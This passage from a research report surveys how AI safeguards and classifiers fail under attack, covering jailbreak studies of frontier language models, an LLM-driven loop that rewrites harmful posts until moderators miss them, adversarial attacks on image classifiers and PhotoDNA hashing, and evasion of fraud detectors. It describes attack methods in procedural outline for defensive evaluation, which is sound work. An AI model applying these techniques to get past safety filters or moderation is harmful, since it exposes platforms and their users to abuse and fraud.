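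The 40-fold figure comes from a single pair of systems. The 10-minute break used a publicly known weakness, so its time excludes however long someone else took to discover that weakness, while the second break required a new method. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as one "between model generations", but AISI's own account doesn't establish that the second system succeeded the first. Progress was also uneven across topics, so reports of break times need to include the topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms.

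The dollar cost of breaking a classifier can combine computing, labour and accounts in one figure, which an operator can compare with what a success is worth to the attacker. Published figures often include only some of those costs.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading language models for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison in dollars that FAR.AI published in July 2026. The attacks used requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer, someone authorised to attack systems to find their weaknesses, assembled another 500 by hand.

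The researchers tested attacks in three stages to save money. They first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
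| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be due to chance, but the exact prices are much less certain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok on cyberattacks, its weakest subject, at $24. A second calculation, in the full report, assumes that the attacker tries candidate attacks one by one and stops at the first reliable one, and it allows for near-duplicates. It puts the cost for cyberattacks at $206, the highest of the four subjects in which Grok broke. The models rank in the same order under both calculations. The announcement also states that a $58 attack extracted harmful information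 in every subject tested, but the full report's cost estimates record no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. Their costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They checked that answers were relevant and specific, but didn't directly check whether they were correct. Most importantly, they left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because these would have cost too much to run at such a scale. The leaderboard therefore lacks the adaptation that the test procedure above requires, and its zeros are weaker evidence than zeros from an adaptive test. It also ranks the models without comparing their false positive rates, so a model that refused every request would rank first.

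The automated judge also makes errors. FAR.AI staff checked it against 600 responses they had labelled by hand. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology, so the counts in the table are probably too low. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. They can't be spread that evenly, because the same tests found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, the previous version, but the zeros in biology are still less reliable than the others. The hand-labelled sample also included 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a real success, so the check couldn't measure how often the judge would miss one from those models.

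FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed techniques, alone or combined, reliably get a model to give usable help with these weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that a developer can meet the standard with publicly described defences that competitors already use. They therefore consider a model that fails to be behind the current state of the art, though one that passes may still be insecure. This is a sensible use of a test with fixed attacks, since a model that breaks under easy, well-known techniques would hardly do better against an attacker who adapts.

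### What "universal" means

AISI broke every system it tested, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two models. These findings are compatible. FAR.AI tested newer models than AISI, whose report covers systems released up to October 2025. FAR.AI also used a fixed set of attacks, while AISI's experts could develop new ones for a particular target.

The two organisations also define a universal jailbreak differently. For FAR.AI, it must work on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in its full report as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model, and adds that the ones it found extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In a shorter summary, AISI describes universal jailbreaks more broadly, as working across a range of harmful request *categories*. An attack that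 worked on 70% of chemistry requests and gave excellent answers would fail FAR.AI's test but might well pass AISI's. One that worked on 80% but gave subtly wrong answers could pass FAR.AI's test and fail AISI's.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or compare them across models. Until there is one, any claim about universal jailbreaks should state the range of requests, the required success rate and the quality of the answers. FAR.AI's ranking of the models, however, stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their threshold between 60% and 90%.

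### What zero successes prove

Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent tries and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,000 attack attempts all fail, a tester can put the attack's success rate below about 0.3%. The limit is about 3% with 100 attempts and 0.03% with 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to false alarms. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 legitimate inputs with no false alarms.

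If the success rate were at the 0.3% limit, the next person to make 1,000 similar attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 comes from the same rule. When FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it calculated the cost as though it had found about three. The result is a lower limit that depends on the size of the search, so ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it to about $140,000 with no change to the models. In the second calculation, Grok and Gemini have the same limit in biology as Claude and GPT. The limit applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

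The rule of three, like the retry formula in the last section, assumes independent tries. If a tester's 1,000 attacks are all variations on ten tricks, and all variations on a trick succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten tries and the limit is about 26%.

The limit covers only attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test, and a larger sample doesn't change that. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks (95% confidence interval about 5% to 8%). When one experienced person chose the combinations from the same 67 techniques, the rate was 77%.

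## How content moderation classifiers fail under attack

Someone who disguises a harmful post has to fool the classifier without confusing the intended readers. There are many ways to do this, because people are very good at working out what odd spelling, slang and allusions mean. In *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), human annotators read 438 rewritten posts that had got past AI moderators and judged that 356 (81%) still conveyed the original harmful intent. A language model had judged 166 of the 438 to be no longer recognisably harmful, but the annotators still saw the harm in 128 of those.

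An attacker can use any version of a message that the audience would understand, but the past posts used to train a classifier contain only a small fraction of those versions.

### Four kinds of change

Attackers can alter a post's characters, words, meaning or images, and each kind of change exploits a different weakness.

| What the attacker changes | What readers still recognise | Weakness in the classifier |
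| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters: spelling, symbols or the way a word is split | The word's sound or shape | It reads text as familiar fragments, and an altered word breaks into fragments it has rarely seen in harmful posts |
| Words: slang or coded terms | A vocabulary they share with the writer | It learned what each word signals from older posts |
| Meaning: metaphor, allusion or an innocent-looking frame | The intent, from context and general knowledge | It has to infer intent, often from a single post |
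| Images: pixels, style, layout or text inside the picture | The scene or the message | The features it computes can change a great deal while the picture looks much the same |

Character changes are the easiest to undo, since software can convert many variants back to standard spelling before the classifier runs. Coded words are harder to handle because someone has to learn their new meanings, and a platform that blocks a coded word outright will also remove posts that use it in the ordinary sense. Allusions are also hard to detect because they may contain no suspicious words.

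The audience somewhat limits how far an attacker can disguise a message. A closed group can invent a private code, but someone advertising a gambling site to strangers needs wording they will understand.

### From Perspective to language models

In 2017, Google released Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is, and opened it to anyone. That year, Hosseini and colleagues reported that small changes to an abusive phrase could lower its score to the level of harmless phrases. Perspective's use still grew, and by 2021 Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop.

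Google is closing Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day and offers users no direct help moving to another tool. It cites improvements in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Once it closes, nobody will be able to rerun those measurements exactly, including the early tests of its robustness.

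Some users are replacing Google's Perspective API with general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, one contributor reports that customers already use a language-model feature for the same job because it adapts better to each community. Such models recognise far more slang and misspellings than a toxicity classifier from 2017, but attackers can still get around them.

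### Twelve rounds of rewriting

Jian and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, built EvoHarmBench from 5,002 real posts on Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms. Every post had escaped moderation until users reported it. The posts contain pornography, abuse, spam, gambling, fraud or advertising that lures people to other services. Moderation experts recorded what each post meant and how its writer had disguised it. The researchers then grouped posts with similar intent and disguise into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts.

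The attack works on one cluster at a time:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster using one shared strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A judge model compares each rewrite with its original and scores, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the harmful intent still is.
4. Another model call works out whether the strategy mostly failed because the moderator caught the posts or because the disguise made them unreadable, and proposes a new strategy. The new strategy replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same posts.

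The moderators were general language models with written instructions for each category of harm. After twelve rounds, a rewrite counted as a success if it passed the moderator and the judge scored its intent at 0.5 or more. Jian and colleagues also gave the moderators the original posts for comparison.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Successful rewrites after twelve rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
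| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The 80.3% includes posts that the moderators would have missed anyway, so it is higher than the usual attack success rate, which counts only posts they had first caught. The rewriting succeeded on at least 68% of those.

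Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average attack success rate of 62.5%, and pornography was the easiest, at 91.7%. GPT-5.5 missed 46.8% of the rewritten abuse but 97.7% of the rewritten gambling and fraud. In one cluster of posts promoting gambling platforms, the moderators caught every original but missed an average of 86% of the rewrites, so testing only the originals would not have revealed the weakness. The success rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker would get much of the benefit in a few rounds.

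The rewriting did even better against three small open models, succeeding 91.2% of the time on average across versions with and without extra training. The small models differ from the leading ones in much more than size, so little can be inferred about the effect of size alone. Jian and colleagues did the extra training on 5,000 ordinary posts from a working moderation system, half of them harmful. Training on attacks generated against the model is a different method of repair, which they did not use here. After the extra training, the rewriting's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5% for the other two. Repeated runs on a subset of clusters varied by about a percentage point, so some of these changes are probably real, but none is large enough to matter much.

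### What the 80% depends on

Attack success depends heavily on which model rewrites the posts. Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for most of the study, partly because it refused fewer requests, and it succeeded 73.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against the same target, Qwen3-32B succeeded 39.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 12.3%. Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so an attacker would have done better to submit those than to rewrite them with GPT-5.5.

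GPT-5.5's figure is low mostly because it declined, returned a harmless version or gave a warning on 79.5% of requests. About 60% of the remaining rewrites succeeded, though GPT-5.5 may have refused the posts that were hardest to disguise. An attacker can choose a model that refuses less often, so 73% seems a better guide to how Gemini would hold up against a determined attacker.

The judge's errors make the headline figure of 80.3% less certain, but the attack is still very effective even on the lowest corrected estimate. When the judge counted a rewrite as readable, human annotators agreed 84% of the time. Jian and colleagues nevertheless call their result a conservative lower bound, because the judge also rejected many rewrites that people could still understand. That argument works only if most of the failed rewrites got past the moderator and failed on readability alone. Correcting for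 both kinds of error puts the true figure between about 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the failed rewrites the moderator had blocked.

The simulated attacker also learns more than most real ones because it receives the moderator's written reason for every decision after each round, whereas Facebook tells blocked spammers very little. Twelve rounds on a cluster of 25 posts use 300 verdicts, and an attacker would need many accounts to get that many from a platform that bans repeat offenders. A real platform can consider an account's history as well as the text.

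Attackers could avoid some of these obstacles by tuning their posts against a different moderator. When Jian and colleagues submitted rewrites tuned against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini to another of the three, between 49% and 55% got past it, which is 14 to 21 percentage points more than the share of original posts that it missed. They did not test whether a strategy tuned on one set of posts works on new ones, which would matter most to a spammer.

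Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, EvoHarmBench does not measure false positives, so GPT-5.5 could lead on the original posts because it is better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones or merely because it is stricter. The original posts had also already escaped moderation once, so the 38.4% average doesn't show how many ordinary harmful posts these models miss. All the posts come from Chinese platforms. Chinese has many characters that sound alike, and writers can split characters into parts, which may give attackers more options than English does. Jian and colleagues argue that the underlying problem exists in every language, which is plausible, but the size of the effect could be quite different in other languages.

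### Image safety classifiers

AI-generated pictures pose a further problem for image moderation because they can differ from the photographs on which many classifiers were trained. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 labelled images, some from the web and some from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. It scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and the share of harmful images caught into one number between 0 and 1.

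On sexual images, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion scored 0.833 for real pictures and 0.727 for AI-generated ones. NSFW_Detector fell from 0.783 to 0.678, and NudeNet from 0.650 to 0.596. A fourth classifier, trained on AI-generated images, improved from 0.692 to 0.815. The drops therefore seem to come mainly from the training data rather than from AI images being inherently harder to classify. Stable Diffusion's filter may also have scored lower because some of the test images could have already passed it when users created them.

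Qu and colleagues traced many of the errors to differences in style and layout. They took 17 real images that three of the classifiers had labelled correctly and altered the style or layout in steps. Accuracy generally fell as the alterations grew stronger, even though the harmful content remained. The sample is small, but an attacker could make these changes without knowing anything about the classifier.

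Hateful images were among the hardest to classify, perhaps because recognising them often depends on knowing what a symbol stands for. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.533 on them. The second-best, GPT-4V, wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images in that category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones.

Deliberate attacks reduced accuracy far more than unfamiliar styles did. Qu and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 1% of its range, on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table shows how often four of the classifiers still labelled real images correctly. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes.

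| Classifier | Random noise | One gradient step | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that general models that process both images and text, such as InstructBLIP and LLaVA, are more robust. Their summary figures average the four columns, which makes every classifier look more robust than it is. NudeNet's average on real images is 29.9%, nearly all of it from its success on random noise. Against the most effective attack, InstructBLIP's accuracy is at most 16.3% and LLaVA's at most 45.8%. The general models are still more robust, but by less than the averages suggest. Both models date from 2023.

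Qu and colleagues conclude from the same averages that most classifiers are easier to attack on AI-generated images. This holds for the older classifiers when the attack takes a single gradient step. But projected gradient descent defeats them almost every time on both kinds of image, so the difference would hardly matter to a capable attacker.

They then fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled images, which raised its accuracy under projected gradient descent to 93%. This is surprising because they had not trained it on attacks, and EvoHarmBench found little benefit from similar training on text. The fine-tuned model answers in a fixed format, which may have made its answers harder for the attack to change. An attack adapted to the new model would help show whether this explains the result.

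### Matching known illegal images

Platforms can detect images that investigators have already identified as illegal without judging the content again. They use a perceptual hash function, which reduces an image to a short code so that similar images get similar codes. If an upload's code is close enough to the code of a known illegal image, the platform flags it. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used function for finding child sexual abuse material. Apple built another, NeuralHash, but dropped its plan to scan users' photos for such material after criticism.

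Perceptual hash functions make troubling errors even when no one is attacking them. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, at least 4,629 of which were near-copies of others. Microsoft does not disclose PhotoDNA's matching threshold, so they tried two settings recommended by earlier research. PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the near-copies and produced one false match at the stricter setting, and missed 17.8% and produced 32 false matches at the looser one. NeuralHash missed 64.7%, but they counted only identical hashes as matches, whereas Apple's system also accepted close ones.

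Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel contrast these results with a claim, repeated by the European Commission in 2023, that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is at most one in 50 billion. They conclude that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher. Part of the gap may come from a difference in units. Their photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, and the stricter setting produced one false match among them, which is reasonably close to the claimed rate if the claim counts comparisons. The looser setting produced one false match per 640 million comparisons, approximately.

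But a platform has to compare each upload with its whole list. With a million codes on the list and the same rates, roughly one upload in 20,000 would be falsely matched at the stricter setting and one in 640 at the looser one. This assumes that all the images are as alike as celebrity portraits. On a separate set of pictures without people, neither function produced any false matches.

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how easily attackers can evade perceptual hashing. Researchers at Imperial College London concluded in 2022 that attackers could bypass it easily, Ralton reports in *Proposed mechanisms to detect illegal content can be easily evaded, study finds*. But *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Facebook's PDQ notably robust against black-box attacks. In *White-Box Attacks on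 PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) have since reported success rates at or close to 100%, both at evading a match and at making innocent images trigger one. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of these attacks affect the version now in use.

The 2024 and 2026 results are compatible if much of PhotoDNA's apparent strength came from the secrecy of its design. Switching to a new hash function would be hard because organisations would have to recompute every code on their lists from the original illegal images, which very few of them can legally hold.

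*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, a method for strengthening existing hash functions without replacing them. When comparing two images, the platform repeatedly adds fresh random noise to both and takes the majority verdict. It also makes small changes to each reference image before publication, so that later copies are harder to alter enough to avoid a match. Across eight hash functions based on neural networks, the average success rate of white-box attacks fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. It was still 30.8% at the largest attack budget, which visibly degraded the images.

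One of the eight functions matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, so its perfect resistance to evasion is meaningless. Excluding it raises the 11.8% only to 13.5%. The protection also increased the share of copies that one function missed after ordinary edits such as cropping, from 0.5% to 23.6%, and for some functions it visibly changed the reference images.

DualShield is much better suited to a photographer looking for unauthorised copies than to a platform looking for known illegal images. The platform can't alter those images before publication because they are already in circulation and attackers have the originals. It can use only the random noise, which on its own reduced the success rate of white-box attacks to 43.8% but barely affected black-box attacks, which succeeded 18.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% against the unprotected functions.

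## How fraud detectors fail under attack

Unlike the writer of an abusive post, who controls every word of it, a fraudster controls only some of the data that a bank uses to score a payment. The rest, such as the card's history and the merchant's record, is data that the fraudster can't edit and often can't see. These limits rule out many attacks that work on text and images. They also make fraud detectors hard to test, because a test that misrepresents them can make a detector look much weaker or stronger than it is.

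### How a payment gets its score

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that scores card payments at the payment company Ant International. When a payment arrives, software assembles a row of features that describe the payment, such as its amount, time and merchant, and summarise past activity by the customer, card and device. A model turns the row into a score, and another program combines the score with hand-written rules to approve or stop the payment. The whole process must finish within a quarter of a second.

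Aggregated features are computed from past payments, such as the number of payments on a card in the past day or the number of recent frauds at a shop's terminal. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that customers and fraudsters generally don't know a terminal's fraud count, so an attacker can't plan around it.

Fraud detectors usually use a set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount exceeds €500, and each path through the tests ends in a score. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, training each one to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost is the best-known software for this. A random forest trains its trees separately on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. A tree's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and an attacker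 has to use trial and error or reuse attacks developed against another model. This makes successful attacks harder to find but does not necessarily make the model robust, as with the rounded score in the section on testing.

Ant stops only the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. For eight weeks in the summer of 2026, three models scored live payments without stopping any. The company's boosted trees placed 7.4% of the fraud in their top 0.5%, an older neural network 16.5% and the new model 29.8%. Although Ant reported these figures for its own product, they are far below the 80% catch rate of the hypothetical payment network in the section on error budgets. Even without an attack, any of these models would have missed most of the fraud.

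Fraud labels also arrive late. A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it, so its training data lacks the newest tricks. Fraudsters get delayed feedback too. Lunghi and colleagues note that investigators may still block the card after a payment has gone through, so an approval doesn't prove that a method is safe to repeat.

Han and colleagues found two kinds of deliberate evasion in their records. Some fraudsters build up ordinary-looking activity on an account before misusing it, which slowly changes the aggregated features. Others retry quickly. In one cluster of histories, fraudsters returned to the same merchant after 95.6% of rejections, typically within five minutes. One of these fraudsters changed some payment details and succeeded on the third attempt, two minutes after the first.

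### Which changes are possible

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes three kinds of constraint on the inputs an attacker can use. The attacker cannot change some features. Every value must have the right type and range, so a count must be a whole number. Features that depend on each other must be consistent.

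Suppose a fraudster tries to buy a €900 phone with a stolen card. A hypothetical linear detector uses the weights below and blocks any payment that scores above 2.0.

| Feature | Weight | Real value | Value after a pixel-style attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount in euros | 0.001 | 900 | 900 |
| Payments on the card in 24 hours, including this one | 0.1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Amount divided by the card's usual payment of €45 | 0.03 | 20 | 12 |
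| Electronics shop (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | **2.60** | **1.96** |

The attack succeeds mathematically, but no real payment could produce the values in the last column. The number of payments must be a whole number, a shop either is an electronics shop or isn't, and €900 divided by €45 must equal 20.

The fraudster could instead wait a day, which would reduce the count to 1 and the score to 2.10, but that is still too high. Spending less works better because it lowers two features at once, and any amount below €540 gets through. A tester who only discarded the impossible row would have found no successful attack and might wrongly conclude that the detector was safe.

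Numerical distance is also a poor guide to whether a change matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature has changed, but the application now describes a riskier borrower, whom the lender may be right to refuse. Conversely, *Detecting organized eCommerce fraud using scalable categorical clustering* (2019), whose method finds fraud campaigns by grouping similar orders, acknowledges that a typing error in an address can make two orders look less alike without stopping the delivery. It recommends relying on features that a fraudster can't alter without making the fraud fail, such as the card number.

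Someone also has to write the constraints down. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) presents a way to learn them from data when no list exists, but fraudsters don't always have to follow the patterns in past records. Many tests still omit some constraints. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks don't fully account for feasibility, borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

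### An early test on a live system

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony, 2021) was one of the first serious attempts to adapt attacks on image classifiers to fraud detection. The researchers trained boosted trees on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. They then ran three standard black-box attacks on the 82 test applications that the model had correctly rejected.

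Every attack failed at first because the attack software stopped searching once an application's score fell below 0.5, while the model rejected anything above 0.192. After the researchers set the software to the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded on every application, but one of them had filled 87% of the fields with values of the wrong type or range. The researchers then forced every value into a valid form and kept the attacks from changing four features, including age and credit history, but the attacks still succeeded every time.

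The constraints may have been too loose. In one published example, the attack changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which a lender could probably verify.

Cartella and colleagues also attacked an unnamed fraud detector in commercial use. They built 44 altered frauds against a substitute model and submitted them to the detector, which scored 35 of them lower than the original frauds and automatically accepted six, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 27%). The acceptance rate was low even though their method assumes that the attacker has the training data, but it is still worrying because the accepted frauds also escaped human review.

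### FraudBench

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much the handling of constraints affects the result. They ran the same attack on the same models in several ways, using four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Main constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCFD: European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the features are anonymised |
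| IEEE-CIS: online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts |
| LCLD: Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Loan arithmetic, consistent account counts, valid categories |
| Sparkov: simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories and ranges |

The main attack was a version of projected gradient descent with full access to a small neural network. It took ten steps and could move each numerical feature by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues compared four versions of the test:

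1. The attack ignores all constraints.
2. The attack ignores all constraints, and the tester discards invalid records afterwards.
3. After every step, the attack repairs the record so that it obeys the dataset's main constraint.
4. The attack makes the same repairs and also leaves alone any feature that a real attacker couldn't change, such as a credit bureau record.

For the loans, the repair recalculates the monthly instalment from the amount borrowed $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

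$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}.$$

For the payments, it restores valid categories, so that a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

The next table gives two results for each test. The first is PR-AUC, which averages the model's precision over all catch rates. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data. The second, in brackets, is the average number of valid records whose classification the attack changed.

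| Dataset | No attack | Constraints ignored | Invalid records discarded | Repaired at each step | Repaired, with features locked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | 0.598 (0) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |

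Discarding invalid records leaves fewer than four successful attacks on the loan data, and the model scores almost as well as it does without an attack. But an attacker who keeps the instalment consistent and changes only the permitted features succeeds on about 2,800 of roughly 26,800 test loans, and the model then ranks loans worse than chance.

Locking features increased the number of valid successes on the loan data. The attack changed about 2,830 classifications with or without the locks, but without them more than a quarter of these successes broke some other rule. The locks probably helped the attack by keeping it away from fields where changes would be invalid.

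They had the opposite effect on online payments, where valid successes fell from 94 to 4. Zeng and colleagues explain that this model relies mostly on features the attacker can't change. Ignoring constraints makes the model look very vulnerable, but a realistic attacker with this budget would barely affect it. Discarding invalid records gives nearly the right result here, but only by luck, because no attacked record survived the filter and the score is therefore the one with no attack.

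As described, even the most realistic version of the attack can never switch from one category to another, though a real fraudster can easily choose a different kind of product. The attack can shift a category's value by at most 0.1, and the repair then restores the category with the highest value, which is always the original one. The results also provide little evidence about CCFD, because Zeng and colleagues tested on 2% of each dataset, which leaves about ten frauds in CCFD.

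They also compared the neural network with XGBoost and an ensemble that averaged the fraud probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. Under a black-box attack that ignored constraints, the neural network scored best on IEEE-CIS, with 0.109 against 0.037 for XGBoost. After the tester discarded invalid records, XGBoost came first with 0.548 and the neural network last with 0.432. On the loans, XGBoost led before this filtering and the ensemble led after it. The rankings after filtering probably reflect mostly the models' ordinary performance, since the neural network then scores within 0.003 of its result with no attack on all three datasets that have constraints.

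FraudBench didn't test XGBoost, the kind of model banks usually use, against an attack that repaired the altered records at each step, so it can't show how XGBoost would perform against one. XGBoost's apparent strength also depends on the attack. On CCFD, it scored 0.774 under the main black-box attack but 0.002, about the level of chance, under a second attack that used only the model's decisions. The second attack may have made larger changes to the records.

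### Which defences helped in FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues tested two defences for the neural network and included the ensemble for comparison. The first defence was adversarial training, in which a developer trains a classifier on correctly labelled attacks against its current version. The second was input validation, which here meant moving any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The scores below come from the version with locked features, except on CCFD, which has no constraints.

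| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training gave the best result on all three datasets with constraints. On the loan dataset, the adversarially trained model scored slightly higher under attack than the ordinary model did without an attack. But the training used the same kind of attack as the test, at the same strength, so these gains may not carry over to a different attack.

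Input validation, which clips each number at three standard deviations from the mean, had little chance of working. An attack that moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely push one past that limit. Clipping also removes real information, such as the size of an unusually large payment, which may be why it lowered the scores on both IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

The ensemble did best on CCFD, which had about ten frauds, and very badly on the other three datasets. On IEEE-CIS it scored no better than chance, although its neural network scored 0.412 on its own. Operators therefore can't assume that adding models will make a fraud detector more robust.

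### A fraudster who learns from declined payments

FraudBench's main attack needs full access to the model. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an attacker who understands in general how fraud detectors compute their features but has no training data and doesn't know the model's weights or the card's history. For each payment, the simulated fraudster sees some fixed details of a card, sets the features they can control and learns whether the payment went through. A reinforcement learning algorithm treats each approval as a reward and makes similar choices more likely, although the hidden card history changes from one payment to the next. The fraudster can't practise safely, because every query is an attempted fraud and a refusal can mean losing the card.

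The researchers tested the attack on a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected extreme values. They compared it with mimicry, in which the fraudster copies typical values from a sample of genuine payments. The table shows the attack's average success rate over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts, and the best result from mimicry.

| Data and features within reach | Model | First 300 | First 4,000 | Mimicry |
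| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic payments, all features | Random forest | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Synthetic payments, all features | Neural network | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Synthetic payments, no aggregated features | Random forest | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Synthetic payments, no aggregated features | Neural network | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| European card payments, a quarter of features | Random forest | 46% | 64% | 34% |
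| European card payments, a quarter of features | Neural network | 88% | 96% | 26% |

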